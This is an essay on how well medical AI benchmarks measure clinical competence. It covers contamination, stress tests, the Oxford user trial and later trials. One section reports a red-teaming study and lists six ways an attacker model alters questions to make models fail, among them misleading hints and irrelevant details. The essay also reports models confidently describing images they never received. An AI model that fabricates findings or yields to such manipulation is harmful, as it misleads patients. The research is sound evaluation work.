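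In a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, described by NEJM Clinician, 11 commercial AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits, some with accented speech, background noise or masks. Six raters marked the notes without knowing who had written them. The AI notes were consistently worse, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Five visits is a small sample, and the unnamed products may have used weaker models than those now leading MedScribe. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a 91% score on clean transcripts reflects the quality of notes in practice.

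### The same score with different mistakes

A model and a doctor can get the same exam score but miss different questions. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) examined this with Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They tested GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and three Claude 4.5 models, each with two prompts, for 12 configurations in total. The best configuration answered 795 of 839 questions correctly (94.8%).

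The researchers also had human candidates' results for 828 questions. All 12 configurations answered the same 668 of these correctly, so any difference between their scores came from the other 160. The researchers then compared how hard each question was for people and for models. The rank correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the order of difficulty was identical for both.

Some of this mismatch is unavoidable, because 668 questions tie as the easiest for the models. To account for this, the researchers simulated models that were stronger versions of the human candidates, with the same advantage on every question. The simulation predicted a correlation of 0.63. The lower observed correlation suggests that some questions are hard for models for reasons that don't affect people. Images may be one reason, since the models did worse on questions with images even when they received the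 images.

Examiners infer more from a score than the number of right answers. A doctor who scores 95% has probably missed only some of the hardest questions, so examiners can reasonably assume that the doctor knows the basics. A model with the same score is more likely to have missed something that nearly every human candidate knows. If the model doesn't know when chest pain needs an ambulance, it could be much more dangerous than the doctor.

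According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, part of an online textbook, a test measures an ability only if differences in that ability cause the differences in people's answers. If a model's errors have other causes, its score may not measure the same ability as a doctor's. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón warn against treating models' and doctors' scores as equivalent evidence of competence. Their results don't show how the models would perform in a clinic, and they ran each configuration only once, on one year's exams.

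### Contamination and private data

Vals AI acknowledges that models may get some MedQA questions right from memory. The company's MedQA score also includes unpublished versions of the questions with racial stereotypes added. But the right answers stay the same, so a model that had memorised the originals could still benefit.

A developer can look for contamination by searching the training data for test questions, but the search may miss translated or reworded copies, and outsiders rarely have access to the data. Outsiders can give a model the first half of a question and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A model that does so has almost certainly seen the question, though one that fails may still have memorised the answer. Outsiders can also alter the questions, or compare scores on questions published before and after the model's training data ended.

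Training on questions similar to those in a test is different from contamination, because the model hasn't seen the test itself. Warner and colleagues offer eight of their benchmarks as training material, with separate questions for testing. Training on this material may still raise a model's score faster than its ability to do anything else.

Keeping test data private, as MedHELM does with some of its datasets, prevents the most common kind of leak, in which a developer collects test questions while gathering other data from the web. Vals AI also keeps its note-writing and coding data private, and it holds back data by patient, which should stop a model from recognising a test patient from another part of the same person's record.

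Private test data still has weaknesses. Testers who use a company's online service have to send it the questions and trust the company not to train on them. A developer who can submit many versions of a model and keep the highest-scoring one will gradually fit the test without seeing the questions. Outsiders also can't find errors in the answer key, because they can't read the questions.

### Benchmarks that renew their questions

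Another approach is to keep replacing the questions. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new cases every week from four online medical communities in English and Chinese. Software turns each discussion into a patient's story, a question and a verified doctor's advice, and discards the case if the advice contradicts medical evidence. A language model then breaks the advice into weighted yes-or-no criteria, about six per case. By February 2026 the benchmark had 2,756 cases.

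GPT-5.2 scored highest of the 38 models tested, with 39.2%. The criteria come from what doctors happened to write in one online discussion, so a model can lose marks for advice that is different but equally good. The score therefore doesn't mean that 61% of GPT-5.2's advice was bad. The automated grader also agreed with physicians less than they agreed with each other (macro-F1 of 0.76 against 0.89).

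Thirty-two of the 38 models scored lower on cases that postdate their training data than on the full set. Yan and colleagues conclude that contamination is pervasive, but the evidence is limited. The largest drop was 4 points, and the newer cases may have been harder. Many of the models were tested on the same new cases, so a harder batch would have lowered most of their scores.

The drop could also come from outdated knowledge. To test this, the researchers gave six models cases from January 2026, with and without access to medical literature. Qwen3-14B, a small model, fell from 15.5% on the full set to 8.7% on the new cases, but scored 15.5% again with the literature. GPT-5.2 fell from 39.2% to 36.8% and recovered only to 37.2%. The small model's recovery suggests that it lacked knowledge, because literature can fill a gap in knowledge but can't restore a memorised answer. However, the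 researchers report no test with literature on older cases, where it might have helped just as much.

LiveClin takes its questions from newly published case reports, and Wang and colleagues plan to replace the whole set every January and July. They estimate that each update costs $53,500 and takes 11 days. The first set has 1,407 cases from early 2025, each with about five multiple-choice questions that follow the patient from the first visit through diagnosis and treatment. Each question adds the same new information regardless of the model's earlier answers, so the test is still static.

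The best model got 35.7% of the cases right, but a case counts only if every answer in it is correct. If a model's errors were spread evenly and independently, that result would correspond to about 80% on individual questions. Much of the gap between the best score and the maximum is due to this strict scoring rule. Doctors found the cases hard too. On a sample of 100, GPT-5 and o3, both from 2025, scored slightly above attending physicians and below the more senior chief physicians. With only 100 cases, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

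GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly 10 points lower on those published after its training data ended. This is stronger evidence of a problem than the small drops in LiveMedBench. Case reports are public articles, so GPT-5 may have read about a patient's diagnosis and treatment without seeing the exam question. Wang and colleagues think outdated knowledge also contributed, but their comparison can't separate its effect from that of having read the cases.

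Replacing a test's questions makes scores harder to compare over time, because one set may be easier than the next. Wang and colleagues keep a private set of questions that they update monthly. GPT-5 scored 36.8% in July 2025 and 34.1% in August, although the model had presumably not changed. The scores of all nine models in the comparison fell by 2.5 to 2.8 points, a surprisingly uniform drop for such different models. To measure progress between editions, testers have to rerun older models on the new questions, as Wang and colleagues intend to do.

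### Has the model mastered the subject, or is the test used up?

A score near the maximum can mean that models have mastered what the test covers, or that the test no longer provides useful information about them. Both are largely true of MedQA. Leading models can answer licensing exam questions, and hospitals can no longer use the benchmark to choose among them.

The best evidence of mastery is a high score on new questions of the same kind. The Spanish exams provide this, since all four models came out in 2025 and the exams took place in January 2026. The models can't have memorised those questions, although some may have resembled questions from earlier years. They also couldn't have relied on superficial clues such as the length of the options, because a program that García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón built to use only such clues got 34.4% right. A large drop on new questions, like GPT-5's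 on LiveClin, would suggest that part of the earlier score came from memory or outdated knowledge.

Researchers can check whether a test still distinguishes between models by seeing whether models with equal scores on it differ on related tasks. The Claude models that tie near the maximum on note writing differ by 14 points on coding, a gap that the note-writing scores alone don't show.

The questions that leading models still miss are worth reviewing individually. Models that score 96% on 1,000 questions miss about 40 each, and item-level data would show which misses they share. A few doctors could review those in a day or two. If the answer key were wrong or debatable for most of them, higher scores on that benchmark would not show greater clinical competence. If the questions were sound, developers would have a short list of medical mistakes to fix.

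## Do models reach right answers by sound reasoning?

A model may answer a question correctly because it has worked out what is wrong with the patient, or because something in the question gives the answer away. The benchmark score is the same either way. Researchers try to distinguish the two cases with stress tests, in which they change a question and check whether the model changes or keeps its answer as it should.

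The question about the man with painful urination could be changed in several ways:

| Change | Sound response |
|---|---|
| The trip was to Lisbon, not Cancun | Still chlamydia |
| A painless genital sore replaces his pain and urine findings | Syphilis |
| Only the four options remain | Decline, or say that any answer is a guess |

A model that always picked chlamydia would pass the first test, so testers also need changes that should alter the answer.

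Some of the shortcuts models take are reasonable. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Illusion of Readiness* that a model might diagnose pneumonia without reading the X-ray, because fever and a productive cough often go with it. Doctors use the same association, and it holds in real patients. Clues that exist only in exams are more worrying. For instance, a model might work out the answer from the wrong options the question writer chose, but it wouldn't have those options when diagnosing a real patient.

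### Taking away the image

Gu and colleagues at Microsoft ran six stress tests on models that can read images. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 26 June 2026, according to Topol (2026). The preprint tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, all of which newer models have since replaced.

Most of the tests used picture quizzes from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short text with one or more images, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. The researchers removed the images from 1,141 JAMA questions and 743 NEJM questions, then did the same with 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The table shows accuracy with and without images for the five strongest models.

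| Model | JAMA | NEJM | NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% → 82.9% | 80.9% → 67.6% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% → 74.9% | 80.0% → 65.0% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% → 82.7% | 80.9% → 67.0% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% → 78.4% | 75.9% → 66.5% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% → 68.9% | 66.9% → 37.3% | 46.3% → 3.4% |

The JAMA column is better evidence about the benchmark than about the models. If the written case is enough to reach the diagnosis, it isn't a mistake for a model to answer without the image. But a hospital shouldn't take a high JAMA score as evidence that a model can read images.

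The last column is more troubling because four of the models answered questions they should not have been able to answer with much better accuracy than the 20% expected from guessing among five options. GPT-4o scored below chance because it often refused to answer, which was the right response but counted as an error.

The other models guessed partly because the prompt told them to reply only with the chosen option, and a student given the same instruction would do the same. In a clinic, though, a model should point out that the scan is missing. *MIRAGE* (2026) found that leading models readily describe images they were never given, including signs of disease. In its most extreme result, a model with no access to the images ranked first on a standard benchmark of questions about chest X-rays.

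### Changing the options

To find out how the models guessed so well, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. When they replaced all four, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is exactly chance. GPT-5 must therefore have got most of its clues from the original wrong options. The test can't show whether it inferred the answer from how the options relate to one another or recognised the whole set from a published quiz.

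When the images were included, the same change raised GPT-5's accuracy from 66.3% to 90.9%. The researchers see this as further evidence of fragile elimination strategies, but anyone would do better once the wrong options were obviously irrelevant.

The researchers' evidence that the order of the options matters is weak. Without images, shuffling the options lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 percentage points, or 10 questions out of 175. With images, shuffling raised it by 4.6 points. The researchers say the rise may be chance, and the drop may be too, since it is of similar size. Without images, o4-mini scored the same whether or not the options were shuffled. The study therefore gives little reason to think that order matters on complete questions, the kind a benchmark normally contains.

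In another test, the researchers replaced the images in 40 NEJM questions with ones that matched a different option, which changed the right answer without changing the text. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%.

Gu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to link particular images with particular answers. This can't fully explain the results, because a model that only repeated the original answers would have scored zero, and GPT-5 was right about half the time. The new images came from a web search and may also have been harder to read, as the researchers concede. In one published example, a picture of porphyria replaced one of dermatomyositis, and GPT-5 still gave the original answer, dermatomyositis. In another, a brain aneurysm replaced a malformation at the base of the skull, and all five models chose Paget disease, which was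 wrong for both images.

The researchers combine the first five tests into a robustness score from 0 to 1, which is 1 minus the average size of a model's unwanted changes. The score is only useful alongside the model's original accuracy, because a model that picked options at random would lose nothing in any of the tests and would get a perfect 1. Applying the formula to the published results gives GPT-4o about 0.95 and GPT-5 about 0.83, although GPT-5 was more accurate in every test that included an image.

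Newer models appear to do better. In a public rerun on part of the study's data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 79 out of 100, compared with an earlier score of 69. The 2025 figures therefore may not apply to current models, but a partial rerun can't establish that these models have stopped relying on such clues.

### Checking the explanation

Gu and colleagues judged models' reasoning more directly, by reading their explanations by hand. Some explanations reached the right answer by describing features the image did not contain. In others, the model misread the image at the start and then built a detailed argument on the mistake. The preprint gives examples but doesn't report how often each problem occurred, so we can't tell whether they are typical.

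On about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD, a benchmark of questions about radiology images, telling the models to think step by step lowered the accuracy of all but o4-mini.

Written explanations are also imperfect evidence of how a model reached its answer. For some of the published examples, the researchers asked GPT-5 for its reasons after it had answered. A model can produce a plausible justification whether or not it used that reasoning to reach the answer. A bad explanation is still a problem for a doctor who relies on it to check the answer.

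Testers can avoid this difficulty by scoring the intermediate steps separately, as a study of 21 models in *JAMA Network Open* did with clinical cases. According to Technology Networks' *AI remains lacking in clinical reasoning abilities*, all the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information, but they did poorly at listing possible diagnoses and planning the work-up. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest overall score, 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest, 64%. Newer models generally did better, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning*. A correct final diagnosis is therefore weak evidence that a model could have guided the investigation that led to it.

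### Similar benchmarks, different demands

Gu and colleagues also examined what the benchmarks require. Three clinicians rated each benchmark from 1 to 3 on ten features, including how many steps of reasoning a question needs and whether the text alone is enough to answer it. The clinicians agreed fairly well, with kappas of 0.67 to 0.90.

| Benchmark | Reasoning needed | Image reading needed | GPT-5's score |
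|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM | High | High | 80.9% |
| JAMA | High | Low | 86.6% |
| VQA-RAD | Low | High | 67.9% |
| PMC-VQA | Low | High | 58.9% |
| OmniMedVQA | Low | Low | 87.4% |

Developers often report these benchmarks side by side as tests of medical image understanding. GPT-5 scores highest on the two that require the least image reading. Its average across all five would be 76%, which is a poor summary of its performance on any of them.

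GPT-5 and o3 beat GPT-4o on all five question benchmarks, but GPT-4o wrote slightly better chest X-ray reports by most of the automatic measures. MedVERSA, a specialised medical model, scored much higher than all three on the reports. A hospital that wants help with X-ray reports would learn little from the question benchmarks.

### None of the other answers

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". In the question about painful urination, this would leave lupus, tuberculosis, syphilis and the new option. A test-taker who understands the case should be able to reject all three diseases.

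A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions, and the researchers dropped the rest. They asked six models to reason step by step through both versions of each question.

| Model | Original questions right | Changed questions right | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 9 points |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 16 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 38 points |

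Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o dropped by 26 to 37 points. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, dropped the least. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score about the same on both versions, because the medicine has not changed. But the task is different, because the test-taker only has to find the best option in the original and has to decide in the new version that every remaining option is bad enough to reject. Medicine often has a second-best treatment that a doctor could defend, so a model that picked one might know the medicine well and use a different threshold for answering "none".

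The clinician's check reduces this problem but can't remove it, since only one clinician judged each question. The study also tested no people for comparison. If doctors lost 15 points on the same change, a model's 16-point drop would be similar to theirs, but Llama's 38-point drop would still be much larger.

### An attacker that adapts

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, *Nature Health*, 2026) reports a red-teaming study, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a system fail. Sixteen models from 2024 and 2025 first answered MedQA questions, with a median score of 86%. Another language model, the attacker, then altered 100 questions that each model had answered correctly. The models got 94% of these questions wrong at some point in the attack.

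The attacker has six ways to change a question:

- replace the correct option with a statement such as "None of the options are correct"
- ask which options are *not* correct
- add more wrong options
- add irrelevant details, such as the diagnosis of a relative or a pet
- add misleading hints, such as colleagues' preference for a wrong answer
- change a measurement to an impossible value, such as a temperature of 48°C, and add an option saying that the text contains false information

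If the model answers correctly, the attacker reads the reply and tries something else, for up to five rounds. It stops at the first wrong answer. The 94% is therefore the share of questions on which a model failed at least once, which can be much higher than its failure rate in any single round:

*Share failing at least once = 1 − (1 − failure rate per round)^number of rounds*

The 94% failure rate is the total after five rounds, although "94% of correct answers failed" makes it sound as though a single small change usually breaks a model. If rounds were independent, a failure rate of 43% per round would be enough to reach that total. Most of the models failed within three rounds, which implies a rate nearer 60%. For o4-mini, the most resilient, 69% of questions led to a failure over five rounds, or about 21% per round. These per-round rates are still high.

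The changes also differ in how much they reveal about reasoning. Asking which options are not correct led to the highest average failure rate, at 60%. For the man with painful urination, a model would have to name lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, and naming only two would count as wrong. This tests careful reading and an unusual answer format as well as medicine, and the marking is stricter. Irrelevant details are a fairer test because patients do mention them. MCML's *Gaps in the Benchmark* (2026), a summary from the researchers' institute, gives the example of someone with a minor rash who brings up a father's heart attack.

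Some of the altered questions were faulty too. Two physicians checked samples and found that 86% of the questions with extra options were valid, compared with 96% or 97% of the reversed questions and those with impossible values. When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers sensibly is marked as failing and the attack ends, so even a few faulty questions per round can noticeably raise the total number of failures.

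A second test used 192 HealthBench conversations and the six models that had done best on them. The attacker picked a criterion that the model's first reply had met, such as sending the patient to an emergency department, and rewrote the user's message once to make the model miss it. The model then missed the criterion 76% of the time on average. Because the attacker had only one attempt, this is stronger evidence of fragility than the MedQA result. But replies vary between runs, so some would have missed the criterion even with the original message. Rerunning the original messages would show how many.

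Pan and colleagues also tested for bias with 415 multiple-choice questions, comparing the most common of five answers before and after each change. Adding one sentence, such as one saying what a senior colleague believes, changed the answer in 81% of cases. Changing the patient's identity, way of speaking or mood each did so in about 24%. Not all of these shifts are errors, because a homeless patient may need a different plan, as Epstein and Hundert's example of the two women with chest pain shows. A shift is clearly unfair only when the new detail is irrelevant to the right care.

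### The same pressure without the attacker

DyReMe, a benchmark in Chinese, also adds misleading material but doesn't keep trying until the model fails. Its software writes new cases from existing ones (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?*). It picks a similar disease to mislead the model, for example by having a patient with sinusitis insist that the problem is gum disease, and then rewrites the message in the style of a particular kind of patient. Another language model checks the case and sends it back for correction if needed.

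GPT-5's accuracy was 73.8% on three ordinary diagnostic benchmarks and 67.7% on the DyReMe cases, a drop of about 6 points. The other models tested dropped by 5 to 10 points. Accuracy here is the average of how often a model ranked the right diagnosis first, in its top three and in its top five.

GPT-5 scored 74.3% on questions altered by an existing method that mainly rewords them, slightly higher than on the originals. Rewording alone made little difference, which suggests that the misleading content or the patients' way of speaking did. It also suggests that memorised wording contributed little to the scores on these benchmarks, although a model could still recognise a reworded case.

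The contrast with the 94% is large, even though both studies add misleading details to cases. The studies differ in their models, questions and purposes. Pan and colleagues searched for a change that would make each model fail, while DyReMe measures accuracy on a set of harder cases. A developer looking for faults to fix would learn more from Pan and colleagues' approach, but a hospital that wants to know how often a model will be wrong needs something closer to DyReMe.

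### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

Stress tests can also examine products that the public uses. In 2026, researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service within ChatGPT, on triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. They wrote 60 vignettes and presented each under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 combinations. ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of the emergencies.

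This is more serious than a lost point on an exam, because someone who follows the advice may stay at home with a dangerous illness. But the 52% is only the rate of wrong advice. Finding faulty reasoning requires comparing replies to the same vignette under different conditions, to see how much the conditions changed the advice. The number of replies also makes the evidence look larger than it is. A single emergency that the system always misjudges produces 16 failures, so a few difficult vignettes could account for much of the total.

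Critics have objected in print that the test resembled an exam more than a conversation. The system had to choose from fixed levels of urgency and could not ask the questions it might normally ask. Advice to go to hospital if breathing gets worse, for example, may be sensible without fitting neatly into one level. The objection makes the 52% a weaker estimate of what happens to users, but it doesn't excuse a system that chooses a low level of urgency for a clear emergency.

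The product has also changed. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. Running the same 60 vignettes in both the original format and free conversation would be a good check on that claim.

### What people would score

Doctors also use shortcuts. They may fix on the first diagnosis they think of or be swayed by a recent case. Pan and colleagues took several of their misleading hints from research on such biases. Exam candidates also learn to guess from clues in the options, and the program that used only such clues got about a third of the Spanish exam questions right.

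A fair comparison would have doctors take the stress tests too. Each doctor would need to be randomly assigned either the original questions or the changed ones, because a doctor who had seen the originals would recognise the altered versions. If doctors and models lost about the same number of points, the change probably made the questions harder for everyone. If only the models' scores fell, the models probably relied on something that doctors don't need.

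Even then, similar scores would not mean similar risk. One doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, while a widely used model could repeat the same mistake with millions of people.

### Adding stress tests to a suite

Suites such as MedHELM could include stress tests with little extra work by running altered copies of their existing questions and reporting the change in score next to the original. Chen and colleagues found that few developers of medical benchmarks do this. Alterations that don't change the right answer would be the easiest to start with because they need no new answer key, though clinicians should still check a sample.

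The results would be most useful with an estimate of how often each problem occurs in practice:

*Extra errors in use = how often the problem occurs × how much it raises the error rate*

Suppose one patient in three offers a mistaken self-diagnosis, and this lowers a model's accuracy by 6 points, the drop GPT-5 showed on DyReMe. The model would then make about 2 more errors per 100 patients. A change that causes failure half the time but occurs in one conversation in 10,000 would add far fewer errors, though it could still matter if they were deadly. The studies above measure how much a change lowers accuracy but not how often it occurs, which would have to come from records of real conversations.

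A model that passes stress tests probably understood the cases it was given. But those cases are still vignettes, in which someone else has already questioned the patient.

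## Do scores predict results when people use the models?

Researchers at Oxford ran a randomised trial that tested how well members of the public decide what to tell a chatbot about a medical problem and what to do about the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues report it in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). The models nearly always identified a relevant condition when they worked alone, but people who used them identified one less often than people who used other sources.

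### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema with friends. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed conditions that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key for conditions.

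The 1,298 participants were UK adults chosen to resemble the national population. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

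The researchers also put the scenarios and both questions directly to the models, 60 times per scenario.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Significantly more often than model users | About as often as model users |

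On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using models, which implies that the control group did so at most about 48% of the time. The control group was also more likely to name a serious condition that needed ruling out.

The fall from 95% to 34% overstates the practical harm in two ways. First, wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a longer list of conditions had more chances of a match. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model can easily list more. Second, choosing the right level of care matters more to a patient than naming the illness, and accuracy on that task fell much less, from 56.3% to just under 44.2%. For Llama 3, the difference on that task between the model alone and its users was not statistically significant.

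The models were therefore mediocre at choosing the level of care even without users. A developer who tested only whether the models could name the condition would have missed this, but a static test of that choice of care would have revealed it.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues checked which conditions each model mentioned in the conversations. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. So about 26 percentage points were lost before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and at least another 34 between that mention and the user's answer.

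To see why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. Several users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be.

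Patients may describe their symptoms vaguely or play them down, but benchmarks usually start after someone has turned that description into a clinical problem. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room. It advised the other, who alone had said that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care, which was the right advice for a bleed around the brain. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, and the University of Oxford lists sensitivity to slight changes in wording among the trial's three main problems. The model may have responded sensibly to the sudden onset, which is an important clue, but the first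 person's symptoms were already too serious to treat with rest in a dark room.

The second loss came when users chose among the model's suggestions. The models' replies contained an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Of the conditions users gave as answers, 38.7% were right, hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Command R+'s replies included a relevant condition most often, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

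Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed the trial to divide up the fall from 95% to 34%:

| Condition | Relevant condition named | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full scenario, one message | 95% | – |
| Users' own words, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Users' own words, whole conversation | 64% | 19 points |
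| Users' final answers | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues argue that better benchmarks could measure the first two drops, since these depend only on what people and models write. The last depends on what people do afterwards, so measuring it requires a study with users. They conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap.

The exact split is less certain than it looks in the table. The researchers acknowledge that the sizes of the first two drops depend on the order in which they made the changes. The last drop is the remainder, so it includes the effect of people giving shorter lists than models. The results also come from only one trial. But the second drop is surprising, because a conversation lets the model ask for missing information, and here it made the results worse.

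### Did any test predict the users' results?

Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted how well people did with the models. They first scored the models on 236 MedQA questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios, then compared each model's score on a topic with its users' results on the matching scenario. The scores and the users' results were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

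This is good evidence that a high MedQA score doesn't guarantee good results with users. It is weaker evidence that the scores contain no useful information, because the headache scenario had only ten questions and tinnitus had six. With ten questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, which would hide all but a strong relationship. The questions were also only loosely matched to the scenarios. For example, a question that mentions pneumonia may ask how to treat it, when the user's task was to recognise it.

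The comparison is also mostly about which topics had good results. A hospital choosing a product needs to know whether a higher-scoring model will give its users better results, and three models are far too few to establish that.

The second test replaced the participants with simulated ones. GPT-4o played the patient in 300 conversations, reading the scenario and asking one of the three models for help. The simulated users chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the real users' results.

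The researchers then used linear regression to see if the simulated results for each scenario predicted the real ones. A coefficient of 0.33 means that if simulated users did 30 points better on one scenario than on another, real users did about 10 points better. A coefficient of 0 means no relationship. The table gives the coefficients with their margins of error. It also gives the correlations they imply, assuming that each regression used the averages for ten scenarios:

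*Correlation = t ÷ √(t² + 8), where t = 2.31 × coefficient ÷ margin of error*

| Model | Level of care: coefficient | Implied correlation | Conditions: coefficient | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.7 | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.6 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.4 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | 0.4 | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.0 |

Bean and colleagues call the simulated users only weakly predictive for the level of care. That description fits the size of the coefficients but understates the correlations. The coefficients are small partly because the simulated users varied so little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did, whereas real people varied. The simulation may therefore have given a fair idea of which scenarios people would get wrong, while greatly exaggerating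 the differences between scenarios. With only ten scenarios, the true correlation for GPT-4o could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

The simulation did not help predict how often users would name a relevant condition. Simulated patients named one nearly twice as often as real users did. These simulated patients followed a short prompt, and more carefully designed ones might behave more like people.

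### How far the result applies

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three it tested. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will also do better.

The participants were also acting out scenarios, so they were not in pain or frightened, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each whatever they answered. Someone with real symptoms has more reason to keep asking, and can answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, such as "does it hurt when you press there?" On the other hand, real patients have to notice their symptoms first, while the participants had all the important ones written out in front of them and many still left some out.

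The trial used only ten scenarios, all involving common conditions that people might recognise without help or find easily on a health website. Models might help more with rare illnesses. Few people saw AI summaries in their search results in 2024, but a control group today would see more of them, so a new trial would partly compare one use of AI with another.

Despite these limits, the trial had a strong design for its main question. The groups were large and randomly assigned, and the researchers registered their plan for the human experiment in advance. They added the tests of the models alone later, to help explain the results, so those comparisons are more exploratory.

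### Trials with later models

No published trial appears to have repeated the Oxford design with a later model. The largest attempt so far is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which finished in July 2025 with 6,360 participants. It compares people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine, according to Veeva, a company that republishes trial registrations. It also compares them with the model alone and with doctors, so it would closely match the Oxford design, but the researchers don't seem to have published any results.

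The best evidence from a later model comes from *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users with real symptoms to one of five chatbots between June 2025 and April 2026. All five used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as consumer chatbots usually do. The other four first asked the user questions, either standard medical ones or ones the model chose, and then gave a final list of possible diagnoses.

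For 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis from a clinician, the researchers checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five diagnoses. The interviewing chatbots listed it about 75% of the time, significantly more often than the chatbot that let users lead the conversation. It made little difference whether the interviewing chatbots asked standard questions or chose their own.

This suggests that models can recover much of the information lost at the start of the Oxford conversations, and that telling them to ask questions may be enough. It could also explain why conversation lowered accuracy in the Oxford trial, where the user usually led. People may not mind being questioned first. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found in interviews and other qualitative work that people valued a model asking for context before answering, even when this delayed the answer by several turns.

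However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the person concluded from it. They therefore did not test for the larger loss seen in the Oxford trial, between the model's suggestions and the user's answer. The accuracy figures also cover only the 9% of participants who reported a diagnosis, and those diagnoses may have been wrong or misremembered. The researchers, most of them at Google, did find similar accuracy (72.6%) in a separate group of 1,509 people from the general US population.

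A small trial in Pakistan is testing a fix for both losses. In Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, one group uses a version of GPT-4o that must ask questions before it suggests anything, then list the possible conditions, how likely each one is and the level of care it recommends. The control group uses ordinary GPT-4o. Because the model is the same in both groups, any difference will come from how it interacts with people. The trial began in July 2026, is due to enrol 220 people and should finish in July 2027.

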